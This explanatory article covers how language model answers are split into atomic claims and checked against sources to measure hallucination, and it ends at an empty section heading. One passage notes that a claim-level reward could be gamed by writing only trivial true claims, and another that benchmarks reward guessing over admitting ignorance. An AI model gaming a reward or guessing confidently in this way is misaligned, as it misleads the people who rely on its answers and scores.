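# Checking Language Model Answers Claim by Claim, and Training on the Results to Reduce Hallucination

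## Why check a model's answer one claim at a time?

Language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to mix true and false statements in their longer answers. To measure a model's accuracy, researchers use claim-level checking: they split an answer into short statements, compare each with a source they trust, and count the failures. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, and some researchers use the verdicts in training, hoping to make the next version more accurate.

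Suppose a model produces this biography of an invented chemist:

> Klara Venzel was a Hungarian chemist. She was born in Szeged in 1911. She studied in Vienna and later taught at the University of Glasgow. She wrote a textbook on dyes and won the Lindqvist Medal. She married Tom Reid and died in 1987.

The text contains ten claims, two per sentence. A good encyclopedia supports eight of them, but it gives her birth year as 1914 and lists other people as the winners of the medal.

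A grader who must call the whole text true or false has to call it false, and would also call a biography with nine errors false. Grading by sentence helps a little. Three of the five sentences pass, so the text looks 60% right even though 80% of its claims are true. The two sentences that fail are each half right, since Venzel did come from Szeged and did write the textbook.

Real answers, like the invented one, mix supported and unsupported claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had people check biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In 40% of sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. Graders could label these sentences "partly supported", but that label is subjective, and they may disagree on when to apply it.

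Grading a whole answer as right or wrong works less well the longer the answer is. ChatGPT's biographies in that study averaged about 35 claims. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, only about one biography in six would contain no errors, so a pass-or-fail grade would largely reflect how much the model wrote.

The unit of counting also changes how large an improvement looks. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025, it graded answers to typical ChatGPT prompts both ways. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from that release, puts errors in 12.9% of the claims by the older GPT-4o and 9.6% of those by its successor gpt-5-main, a fall of about a quarter. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, which is nearly half. (The comparison is not quite clean, because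 the claim count includes minor errors and the answer count leaves them out.)

Judging an answer as a whole is still the right approach for some purposes. Someone about to act on medical advice wants to know whether anything in it is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often answers contain any error, using conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both whole-answer and claim-level measures. But a single verdict doesn't show where the error is. By checking every claim, Min and colleagues found that accuracy dropped towards the end of a biography and was much lower for obscure people. Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known subjects and 16% of its claims about the rarest.

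### Where fluent falsehoods come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the words of a very large body of text (the pretraining data), much of it from the internet. Later training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

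Pretraining teaches a model what text looks like, and a wrong birth date looks like a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT correctly named Carnegie Mellon as the university, but it gave a plausible but wrong title and the year 2002 instead of 2001. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

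One might blame errors in the pretraining data, and models do repeat those. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make mistakes even if its data contained none. Their argument starts from an apparently easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The sorter faces a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and its failure rate there puts a floor under the model's own error rate when it writes:

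error rate ≥ 2 × (sorter's failure rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The middle term is tiny for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their probability in the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. So the model must often write falsehoods where a sorter must do badly, as with birthdays, since no pattern connects a person to a date.

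For arbitrary facts of this kind, the minimum error rate simplifies to roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. ChatGPT's poor record on obscure people fits this account but barely tests it, because nobody counted how often each fact occurred in ChatGPT's training data.

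Falsehoods are avoidable despite the proof, since a program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never err. Later training could move a model in that direction but often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how the field scores models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the result with a test of short factual questions, on which accuracy alone ranks the older o4-mini above its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%.

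### Unfaithful and untrue

These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, but researchers do not agree on what the term covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes an honest "I don't know". An audit in the same paper found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination use that definition. Claim-checking work mostly uses a broader one, close to the definition in *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which counts any statement in a model's output that does not agree with established knowledge or with the text the model was given.

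That definition covers two different failures. A model's summary of an article is unfaithful if it contradicts the article or goes beyond it. A model's answer from memory is untrue if it conflicts with what people know about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats both as inaccurate modelling of some reference "world". This view is useful because it requires anyone who reports a hallucination rate to say which world they mean.

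Either failure can occur without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016. The article never gave the year, so this detail was unfaithful, though correct. The BBC journalist's own summary had also added it. Conversely, if an article misstates Venzel's birth year and a summary repeats the mistake, the summary is faithful but untrue.

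Whether a summary should be marked down for adding true information from outside the article is a policy choice. Maynez and colleagues would accept such an addition if it makes the summary better, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that it could. Ravichander and colleagues count every unsupported statement in a summary as a hallucination, even if it is correct. The choice made little difference to the totals in 2020, when trained annotators judged summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that more than 90% of the material systems had added was wrong. But the systems with pretraining had the largest share of correct additions, so the strict rule may well penalise more true statements in newer models.

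Researchers also call hallucinations "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they define "extrinsic" in different ways. For Maynez and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from the source document. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word for content that departs from the model's training data.

### Split, check, count

The method has three steps. The first, splitting or decomposition, turns an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be judged true or false on their own. "She was born in Szeged in 1911" becomes one claim about where she was born and another about when. In some tasks, each claim is a single item. HALoGEN, the benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, counts each software package that a program imports as one claim, and does the same for each paper title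 in a list of references.

Next, a verifier checks whether a chosen knowledge source supports each claim. The verifier may be a person, a program or another language model, and the knowledge source may be an encyclopedia, a database, an index or the article the model had to summarise. The share of claims that are supported is called factual precision, and it is 80% for the Venzel biography.

Min and colleagues deliberately call claims "supported" rather than "true", because they check each claim only against a source that its users consider reliable. Such a source can still be wrong. In one of their cases, a Wikipedia table listed one award that a film producer had won for a film, while the text of the same page listed several. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that no single body of established knowledge exists, so they fix one source for each task. Another researcher could pick a different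 source and get different verdicts on the same answers.

The idea of counting small units of content came from research on summarisation. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid protocol, a way for people to grade summaries more consistently. According to *QAPyramid* (2024), experts break a human-written reference summary into small content units, and annotators then mark whether a system's summary contains each one.

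FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, credits those units as the basis for its atomic facts. Pyramid graders measure how much of the reference a system covered, whereas FActScore measures how much of the system's output the source supports. Experts can split a reference summary once and reuse the units for every system, but each new model answer has to be split separately. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version and ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

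Automation made the method practical for companies. For part of its GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer, then look them up on the web in batches of ten.

### Measurement and training

The first use of the counts is to measure which of two models makes fewer unsupported claims, on which subjects, and how much a new release improves on the last. A verifier that makes some mistakes can still be useful for this, provided its mistakes don't favor one model over another.

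Checking claims separately can also provide feedback for training, where it could help with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts of an answer earned its reward. If the Venzel biography receives one low reward because it contains errors, training makes all of it less likely, including the eight correct claims. With a separate verdict on each claim, training could penalize only the birth year and the medal. But if the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a model can get a perfect score by writing only that Venzel was a chemist. Training also passes on the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier accepts the false claim about the Lindqvist Medal, the model becomes more likely to invent other awards for her.

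## How is a long answer split into claims?

Today a language model usually does the splitting, following written instructions and a few worked examples. Suppose the biography of Klara Venzel had contained a fuller sentence about her textbook:

> She wrote a beautifully clear textbook on dyes while teaching in Glasgow, and won the Lindqvist Medal for it in 1956.

Cutting this into single pieces of information gives six claims:

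- She wrote a textbook on dyes.
- It was beautifully clear.
- She wrote it while teaching in Glasgow.
- She won the medal.
- She won the medal for the textbook.
- She won the medal in 1956.

The verifier receives each claim separately, so "She won the medal in 1956" would not identify the woman or the medal. The next step, called decontextualisation, replaces "she" with "Klara Venzel", "it" with "Klara Venzel's textbook on dyes" and "the medal" with "the Lindqvist Medal". The last step leaves five claims by dropping the claim that the book was beautifully clear, which no source could settle. A source could settle whether a reviewer had called the book clear, but the sentence does not mention a reviewer.

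### What each method changed

To produce claims, FActScore only splits the text. In the human study by Min and colleagues, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the claims and annotators corrected them. The automatic version leaves out the correction. Its code breaks a biography into sentences, finds similar sentences that people have already split, and shows these to the model as examples to copy (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*).

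This approach suits biographies and little else, according to Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VERISCORE* (2024). From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, the approach extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", without replacing "his" with the actor's name. The pronoun does little harm in FActScore because it adds the subject's name to every search. But if the answer were about several people, nobody could tell from the claim alone who "his" referred to. FActScore also extracts everything in a sentence, even what can't be checked.

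SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 for topics beyond biography, adapts FActScore's instructions and adds two steps. A model rewrites each claim to clear up vague references, then judges whether the claim is relevant enough to check. *VERISCORE* reports that these steps are slow (GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time) and that the relevance check discards some claims that a verifier could have checked.

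Song and colleagues instead built VeriScore, which does the whole task with one instruction. The model reads a sentence along with the sentences around it and returns either a list of checkable, self-contained claims or "No verifiable claim". It keeps dates and places in the claims they qualify.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, separate the steps again and add one for ambiguity. Their method, Claimify, first removes whatever nobody could check, then looks for phrases with more than one reading. In one example, AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. If the surrounding text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, most readers would choose the second reading. If the text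 only calls both companies environmental pioneers, readers can't tell which is meant, and Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. The model then splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts anything it has inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method by Miriam Wanner and colleagues that splits text into claims and rewrites them. All four methods used GPT-4o to process answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Human annotators had marked 63% of the sentences as containing a factual claim.

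| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Other sentences that yielded none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including most of the sentences that had no factual claims. VeriScore rarely did that, but it skipped a third of the factual sentences, so any errors in them were never checked. Claimify best balanced these two kinds of error, but its own inventors ran the test, they used only one dataset, and one of them was among the three annotators.

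Deciding what counts as checkable is hard for people too. The annotators' agreement score was only 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models also make mistakes at this. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of 580 sentences from answers about videos described something a viewer could directly observe. The best model averaged 84.2% accuracy across the two kinds of sentence.

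### How much context does a claim need?

A claim can name everyone it refers to and still leave out context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashes with the host's free-market views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own. But a search might show that Smith opposes regulation in health care, and the verifier would then reject the claim even though the original sentence was correct.

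Names can also be ambiguous. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes two methods that concentrate on this problem: Molecular Facts, by Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett, and DnDScore, the scoring system built on DnD. Both are meant to make clear which person or thing a claim is about with as few added words as possible. However, the added words can be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson object that Molecular Facts takes them from the model's memory rather than from the answer. For example, if an answer correctly called Klara Venzel Hungarian and the splitter changed her name to "Klara Venzel, the Austrian chemist", the claim would contain an error that was not in the answer.

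Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing for missing context by checking whether adding it would change the verdict. For each claim, they had a model write a second version with as much context as possible. They then searched the web separately for each version and compared the verdicts. When they searched with Google, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's, with the other two methods in between. Some of those differences may come from the searches rather than the missing context. Extra context could also make the search less effective. For about 6% of claims, the search for the short version found evidence that supported both versions, but the search for the long version didn't find support for the long version.

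### Too small or too large

No rule determines when to stop splitting a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that it could be split further, down to "California exists". Claims like that are almost always true, so counting them raises an answer's factual precision without making the answer more accurate.

Small claims can also lose the meaning they had in the original sentence. For example, if "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" becomes "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the verifier would accept the claim on evidence about the wrong man.

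Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. One of their tests turns each claim into a question and measures whether the model answers it consistently. The splitter extracted "Katherine Ryan was an actor" from a sentence calling her a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has five correct answers, so a model could give a different one each time without making a mistake. In most cases, this test worked better on whole sentences than on claims.

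Errors are easier to miss in claims with several parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, that support can outweigh a contradiction of the third. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly found that the verifier accepted multi-part claims when it had evidence for only some of the parts.

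Liu and colleagues designed TriQua to grade the parts of a claim separately while keeping their context. Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim false. RefChecker, which writes every claim as a subject, a relation and an object, splits it into three. One of these is that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the year or the exclusion. TriQua stores the population figure as a core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The verifier reads all three together but can mark each one wrong separately, and each counts as one unit in the score.

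Counting qualifiers separately brought automatic scores somewhat closer to human ones. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the average gap on ChatGPT's biographies was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when each claim counted as a whole. The comparison favours small units, though, because the human scores came from counting FActScore's small claims.

There may be no single right size for a claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed instructions for splitting text work poorly when some passages contain many more facts than others, and proposes adjusting the size of the claims to suit the passage.

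### Does splitting help the verifier?

One reason to split an answer is that a verifier may judge small claims more accurately than large ones. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) reviewed the evidence and found that some studies reported gains from splitting and others losses. Later results are just as mixed.

In a common experiment, a verifier judges short claims with known labels, first whole and then in parts, where a split claim passes only if every part does. Tang, Laban and Durrett's *MiniCheck* (2024) ran this experiment on claims that typically split into two to four parts. GPT-4 did about equally well either way, and smaller models built for fact-checking did not consistently improve with splitting. Because splitting also took two to four times as much computation, *MiniCheck* advises against it until someone shows a clear gain in accuracy.

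Liu and colleagues got a similar result with much newer models, even though they were testing their own splitting method, TriQua. They supplied the evidence for each claim, so the verifier did not have to search for it. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, judging claims whole scored 86.2 on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. TriQua scored 85.9, VeriScore 83.6 and RefChecker 81.1. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, TriQua scored four points lower than judging claims whole.

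Most of TriQua's shortfall came from rejecting supported claims, as expected when every part of a claim has to pass. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true statements and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 19% of true claims that have been split into four parts. Liu and colleagues read 50 of the smaller model's errors and found that flawed or ambiguous labels in the dataset were one of the main causes, along with TriQua's strictness, so not every apparent error was real.

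Splitting a claim can help when each sub-claim gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about six points on the PHEMEPlus dataset when every sub-claim came with evidence chosen for it. The gain vanished when the sub-claims all shared the original claim's evidence. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by almost seven points. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) also found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made results worse, mainly because some questions distracted the model from the central point.

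These experiments are less informative about long answers, where the realistic alternative to checking claims is checking sentences, and there the evidence favours claims. Bouchard and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the same material. The two models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences, probably because a sentence can mix correct and incorrect claims. It therefore makes sense to split a long answer far enough to separate its true parts from its false ones, but there is little evidence for splitting it further.

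### How reliable is the extraction?

Current models extract claims very accurately from straightforward factual text. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer. Another 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own, and the model missed only three claims.

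More specialised text causes more problems, though most are small. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 passages. Five of these were slight changes of meaning, and none was an invented or omitted claim. Correcting the faults by hand changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 passages.

The choice of model also matters. Lage and Ostermann measured how similar in meaning the claims extracted by four freely available models were to the human-corrected claims from the FActScore study. Google's Gemma and the open-source Olmo scored about 0.87 and 0.86, but a Qwen model scored 0.62, apparently because it explained its reasoning at length. The measure compares each extracted claim with the closest human one, so it would not detect omitted claims.

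In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the authors also read 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two facts.

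This instability is compatible with Bouchard's 99.8%. Bouchard's team checked whether each claim matched the answer, whereas Amatya's team compared entire lists, which differ if even one claim does. Most of the models in Amatya's study wrote answers with 23 to 33 claims on average. If each of 25 claims had a 97% chance of coming out the same in a second run, the full lists would match only 47% of the time. VeriScore also extracts only checkable statements, and it may include a borderline opinion in one run and omit it in the next.

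Two lists of claims can both be faithful to a sentence yet give it different scores. Suppose Venzel did write her textbook while teaching in Glasgow but never won the medal. One run might extract the five claims listed earlier, of which two are true, so the sentence scores 40%. Another run might leave "Klara Venzel won the Lindqvist Medal for her textbook on dyes in 1956" as a single claim, so two of three claims are true and the sentence scores 67%. The annotators in Min and colleagues' study could limit this problem by marking a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim, but FActScore's automatic verifier can only choose between supported and not supported.

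Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of this random variation, but not consistent biases, such as when a splitter cuts one model's long sentences more finely than another model's short ones.

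## How is each claim checked, and how often is the check wrong?

A verifier first searches for evidence to check a claim such as "Klara Venzel won the Lindqvist Medal in 1956". VeriScore uses the claim as a Google query and keeps the title, link and short excerpt of up to ten results. FActScore searches a copy of Wikipedia and keeps the five passages that best match the person and the claim. A language model then reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim. FActScore gives the model the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?".

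The ideal search result would be a list of the medal's winners. But the search might return only a short biography of Venzel that doesn't mention awards, leaving the verifier with no evidence about the medal. To make this less likely, *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a verifier called VERIFY. After each search, the model judges whether the results are relevant and writes a better query, for five rounds in all.

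Without a search, the verifier has to rely on its memory, which may contain the same errors as the answer. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the claims in its own biographies without any evidence, it accepted 90% of them, while human annotators with access to Wikipedia accepted 58%. When ChatGPT was given retrieved passages, it accepted 65%.

For some claims, a program can replace the reading with an exact lookup. HALoGEN, for example, can check an imported software package by looking for its name in an index. A lookup takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it only establishes that the name exists. If a model makes up a package name that someone has registered for another purpose, the name will pass the check.

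Other verifiers, such as MiniCheck, are small models trained only to judge whether one text follows from another. *VERISCORE* describes another, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and had an F1 score of 84.1 against human labels. Their main advantage is price, since checking 400 answers with OpenAI's models had cost $1,038. But a model trained to copy GPT-4o's verdicts can also learn its mistakes.

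### Contradicted or just not found?

The evidence can support a claim, contradict it, or not contain enough information to settle it. Many methods merge "contradicted" and "not enough information" into one label, "unsupported". A list of winners without Venzel's name contradicts the claim about her medal, while a short biography that leaves out awards does not settle it. With merged labels, the claim is labeled "unsupported" in both cases, even if she did win.

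When contradicted and unsettled claims share one label, contradictions can be a small part of it. For *VERISCORE*, three annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unsettled. Counting the last two groups together gives a failure rate of 45%, although the evidence contradicted less than 3% of the claims. VeriScore merges the two labels because contradictions were so rare and because the models did worse when choosing among three labels.

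Many claims that the check cannot settle may be true. VERIFY gives these claims a separate label, "undecidable", and two annotators who investigated 570 of them found that 57% were factual. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore count an undecidable claim as half an error when they look for prompts that cause hallucinations.

Merging can also penalise a model for its style. In the same study, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models had a smaller share of unsupported claims but a larger share of undecidable ones, which lowered its factual precision to about the smaller model's level or below. One reason was that it often used adjectives. It called a guidebook to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation", which VERIFY could not decide, while the smaller model called the book a guide, which was counted as a supported claim.

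A separate label for contradicted claims can be quite reliable. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an automatic verifier on 188 of the 200 claims it had marked as refuted. The label might be less reliable for biographies, because details of someone's life are probably harder to refute than figures in an investment memo.

### Supported by which source?

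Amatya and colleagues tested five training methods meant to make models more factual, and also measured how much the choice of source affects the check. They applied each method to the same Llama model and used VeriScore to check biographies written by the original and trained versions. The verifier found support for 35.1% of the original model's claims when it used web search, and for 14.0% when it checked the same claims against the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

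Precision fell by about twenty points for all versions that wrote full-length answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly every claim that the passages did. Most of the drop therefore came from claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover or that the search within the article missed.

Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. The methods FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A team that used only Wikipedia could have reported an improvement that does not appear in the web results.

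Human annotators face the same problem when a source doesn't mention something. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, all from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. Seven were marked unsupported largely because the relevant pages didn't mention them. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out. Another was that Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The omission is stronger evidence against this claim, because neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other.

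Another three of the 30 were annotation errors. In one, Wikipedia did name Zamfir Arbore as a staff member at *Românul*, but on the page about *Românul* rather than the page about him.

### An audit of 300 claims

Two members of Amatya's team also checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand. They took 300 claims, 200 of them from biographies. VeriScore had accepted half of the 300 and rejected the other half. Each annotator saw the claim, the sentences around it and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They had to judge from this evidence alone, and the team counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not settle it.

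The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 75%, which is about the same rate. Where the annotators gave the same label, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time. That figure probably overstates VeriScore's accuracy slightly, because claims on which people agree tend to be easier.

VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting claims it should have accepted. Among the claims on which the two annotators agreed, its verdict was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both annotators thought the search results supported the other 35%.

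This makes a model look less accurate than it is. Out of every 100 claims in the original model's biographies, VeriScore accepted about 35 and rejected 65. If the audit's percentages apply to them, the claims divide as follows:

| VeriScore's verdict | Claims | Actually supported | Actually unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Rejected | 65 | 23 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 43 |

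This rough correction lowers the error rate from 65% to 43%. The 65% figure for rejections is based on only about 80 claims, and sampling error alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from 36% to 50%. The audit also included claims from other kinds of answers, on which VeriScore may be more or less reliable. The corrected rate still includes claims that the search results did not settle, so the share that is actually false could be lower.

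### False alarms when errors are rare

Other verifiers are also more reliable when they accept a claim than when they reject one. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which three copies of GPT-4o-mini debate each claim and then vote. On four of five datasets, 89–94% of the claims it accepted were true, but only 55–70% of those it rejected were false. On the fifth, which had almost as many false claims as true ones, both figures were about 70%.

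The mix of true and false claims matters because a verifier has more chances to raise a false alarm when most claims are true. One of the datasets, BingCheck, originally had 3,581 true claims and only 42 false ones. To balance it, Ning and colleagues kept all the false claims but only 100 of the true ones. On this smaller set, their system wrongly rejected 14% of the true claims and caught 76% of the false ones.

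At the same rates, the checker would reject about 533 claims in the full dataset, and about 501 of them would be true. The measured error rate would be nearly 15%, while the real one is 1.2%. So a correction calculated from one set of answers, like the one for VeriScore above, can't simply be applied to another.

Harder prompts lessen this problem by producing more real errors. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult questions that people had checked were clear and answerable. Human evaluators found that about 40% of the claims in leading models' answers were not factual, compared with about 10% on other prompt sets. At its BingCheck error rates, the debate system would measure the 40% as 39% and the 10% as 20%. The 39% is almost right only because missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

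### Do debate and newer models help?

Debate produces uneven gains. On FELM-WK, a set of claims that require world knowledge to check, Ning and colleagues' system scored an F1 of 64 for detecting false claims, against 51 for SAFE. On Factcheck-Bench it scored 67, below SAFE's 74. Search contributed more than debate on BingCheck, where removing search lowered F1 on false claims from 73 to 57, while removing debate lowered it to 64.

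Discussion among models can correct a mistake or spread it. In one example, all three models first rejected a clumsily worded claim that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines contain live but weakened viruses. One then reversed its verdict because its first had focused on unnecessary details, and the other two followed. But when the system stopped as soon as the models agreed, it often accepted an error they shared. Using models from three different companies did not help, because they led one another into errors more often.

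Comparisons with human labels are also limited because the labels can be wrong. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier test in which SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76.

Using a newer model as the verifier improves accuracy modestly. *ElementCheck* (2026) replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.6-27B and kept the claims and evidence the same. Balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, rose from 71% to 75% with two labels (guessing would score 50%) and from 54% to 58% with three (guessing would score 33%).

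Accuracy also varies widely between subjects. *GANDR* (2026) tested a verifier for legal answers against two annotators with legal training. The verifier caught 87.5% of the claims the annotators would have questioned, and the annotators agreed with 80% of its flags. In *Peerify* (2026), no verifier got more than 38% right on 300 claims from peer reviews, though nearly half of those claims were subjective. Better search would not have fixed this, because changing the search method changed accuracy by only a few points, and the verifiers still did badly when they had the full context instead of selected passages.

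### Comparing models with an imperfect verifier

A verifier that misjudges many claims can give an accurate overall score if its mistakes cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a combination of two weaker methods, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. The combination made mistakes in both directions, and its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT came within 1.4 points of the human scores. This makes the combination good enough for comparing models but less useful for training that relies on individual verdicts.

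A verifier may judge some models' claims more strictly than others'. Lage and Ostermann also tested their four freely available models as verifiers on the human-labelled claims from the FActScore study. The table compares the percentage of claims each verifier accepted with the percentage humans accepted.

| Verifier | InstructGPT's claims | ChatGPT's claims | Perplexity AI's claims | Gap between InstructGPT and Perplexity AI |
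|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All four verifiers ranked the models correctly but understated the gap between the best and the worst. Qwen's estimate was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for Perplexity AI, so testing it on InstructGPT alone would have made it look excellent.

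Model rankings are fairly stable when the models' scores are far apart. Lage and Ostermann scored ten models using Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to check them. GPT-4 scored 50.1, down from 73.1 in the original FActScore study, but the ten models stayed in the same order.

Closely matched models are harder to rank. On the hardest prompts in *FactBench*, GPT-4o's factual precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with another method, Factcheck-GPT. FActScore ranked a Llama model narrowly ahead of GPT-4o, while the other three methods ranked GPT-4o first.

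Some of that spread comes from how the methods split the text, and some from what they do when a search finds nothing. VERIFY marks the claim as undecidable, whereas Factcheck-GPT relies on the model's memory instead. The two can also disagree in other cases, such as a claim that "Prompt Engineering", the practice of writing instructions for models, is a software platform, which Factcheck-GPT accepted and VERIFY rejected. But when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave both methods the same claims, Factcheck-GPT's verdicts generally matched the human labels more often. VERIFY's scores for whole answers followed the human scores more closely.

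## How do the verdicts become a score, and what does the score miss?

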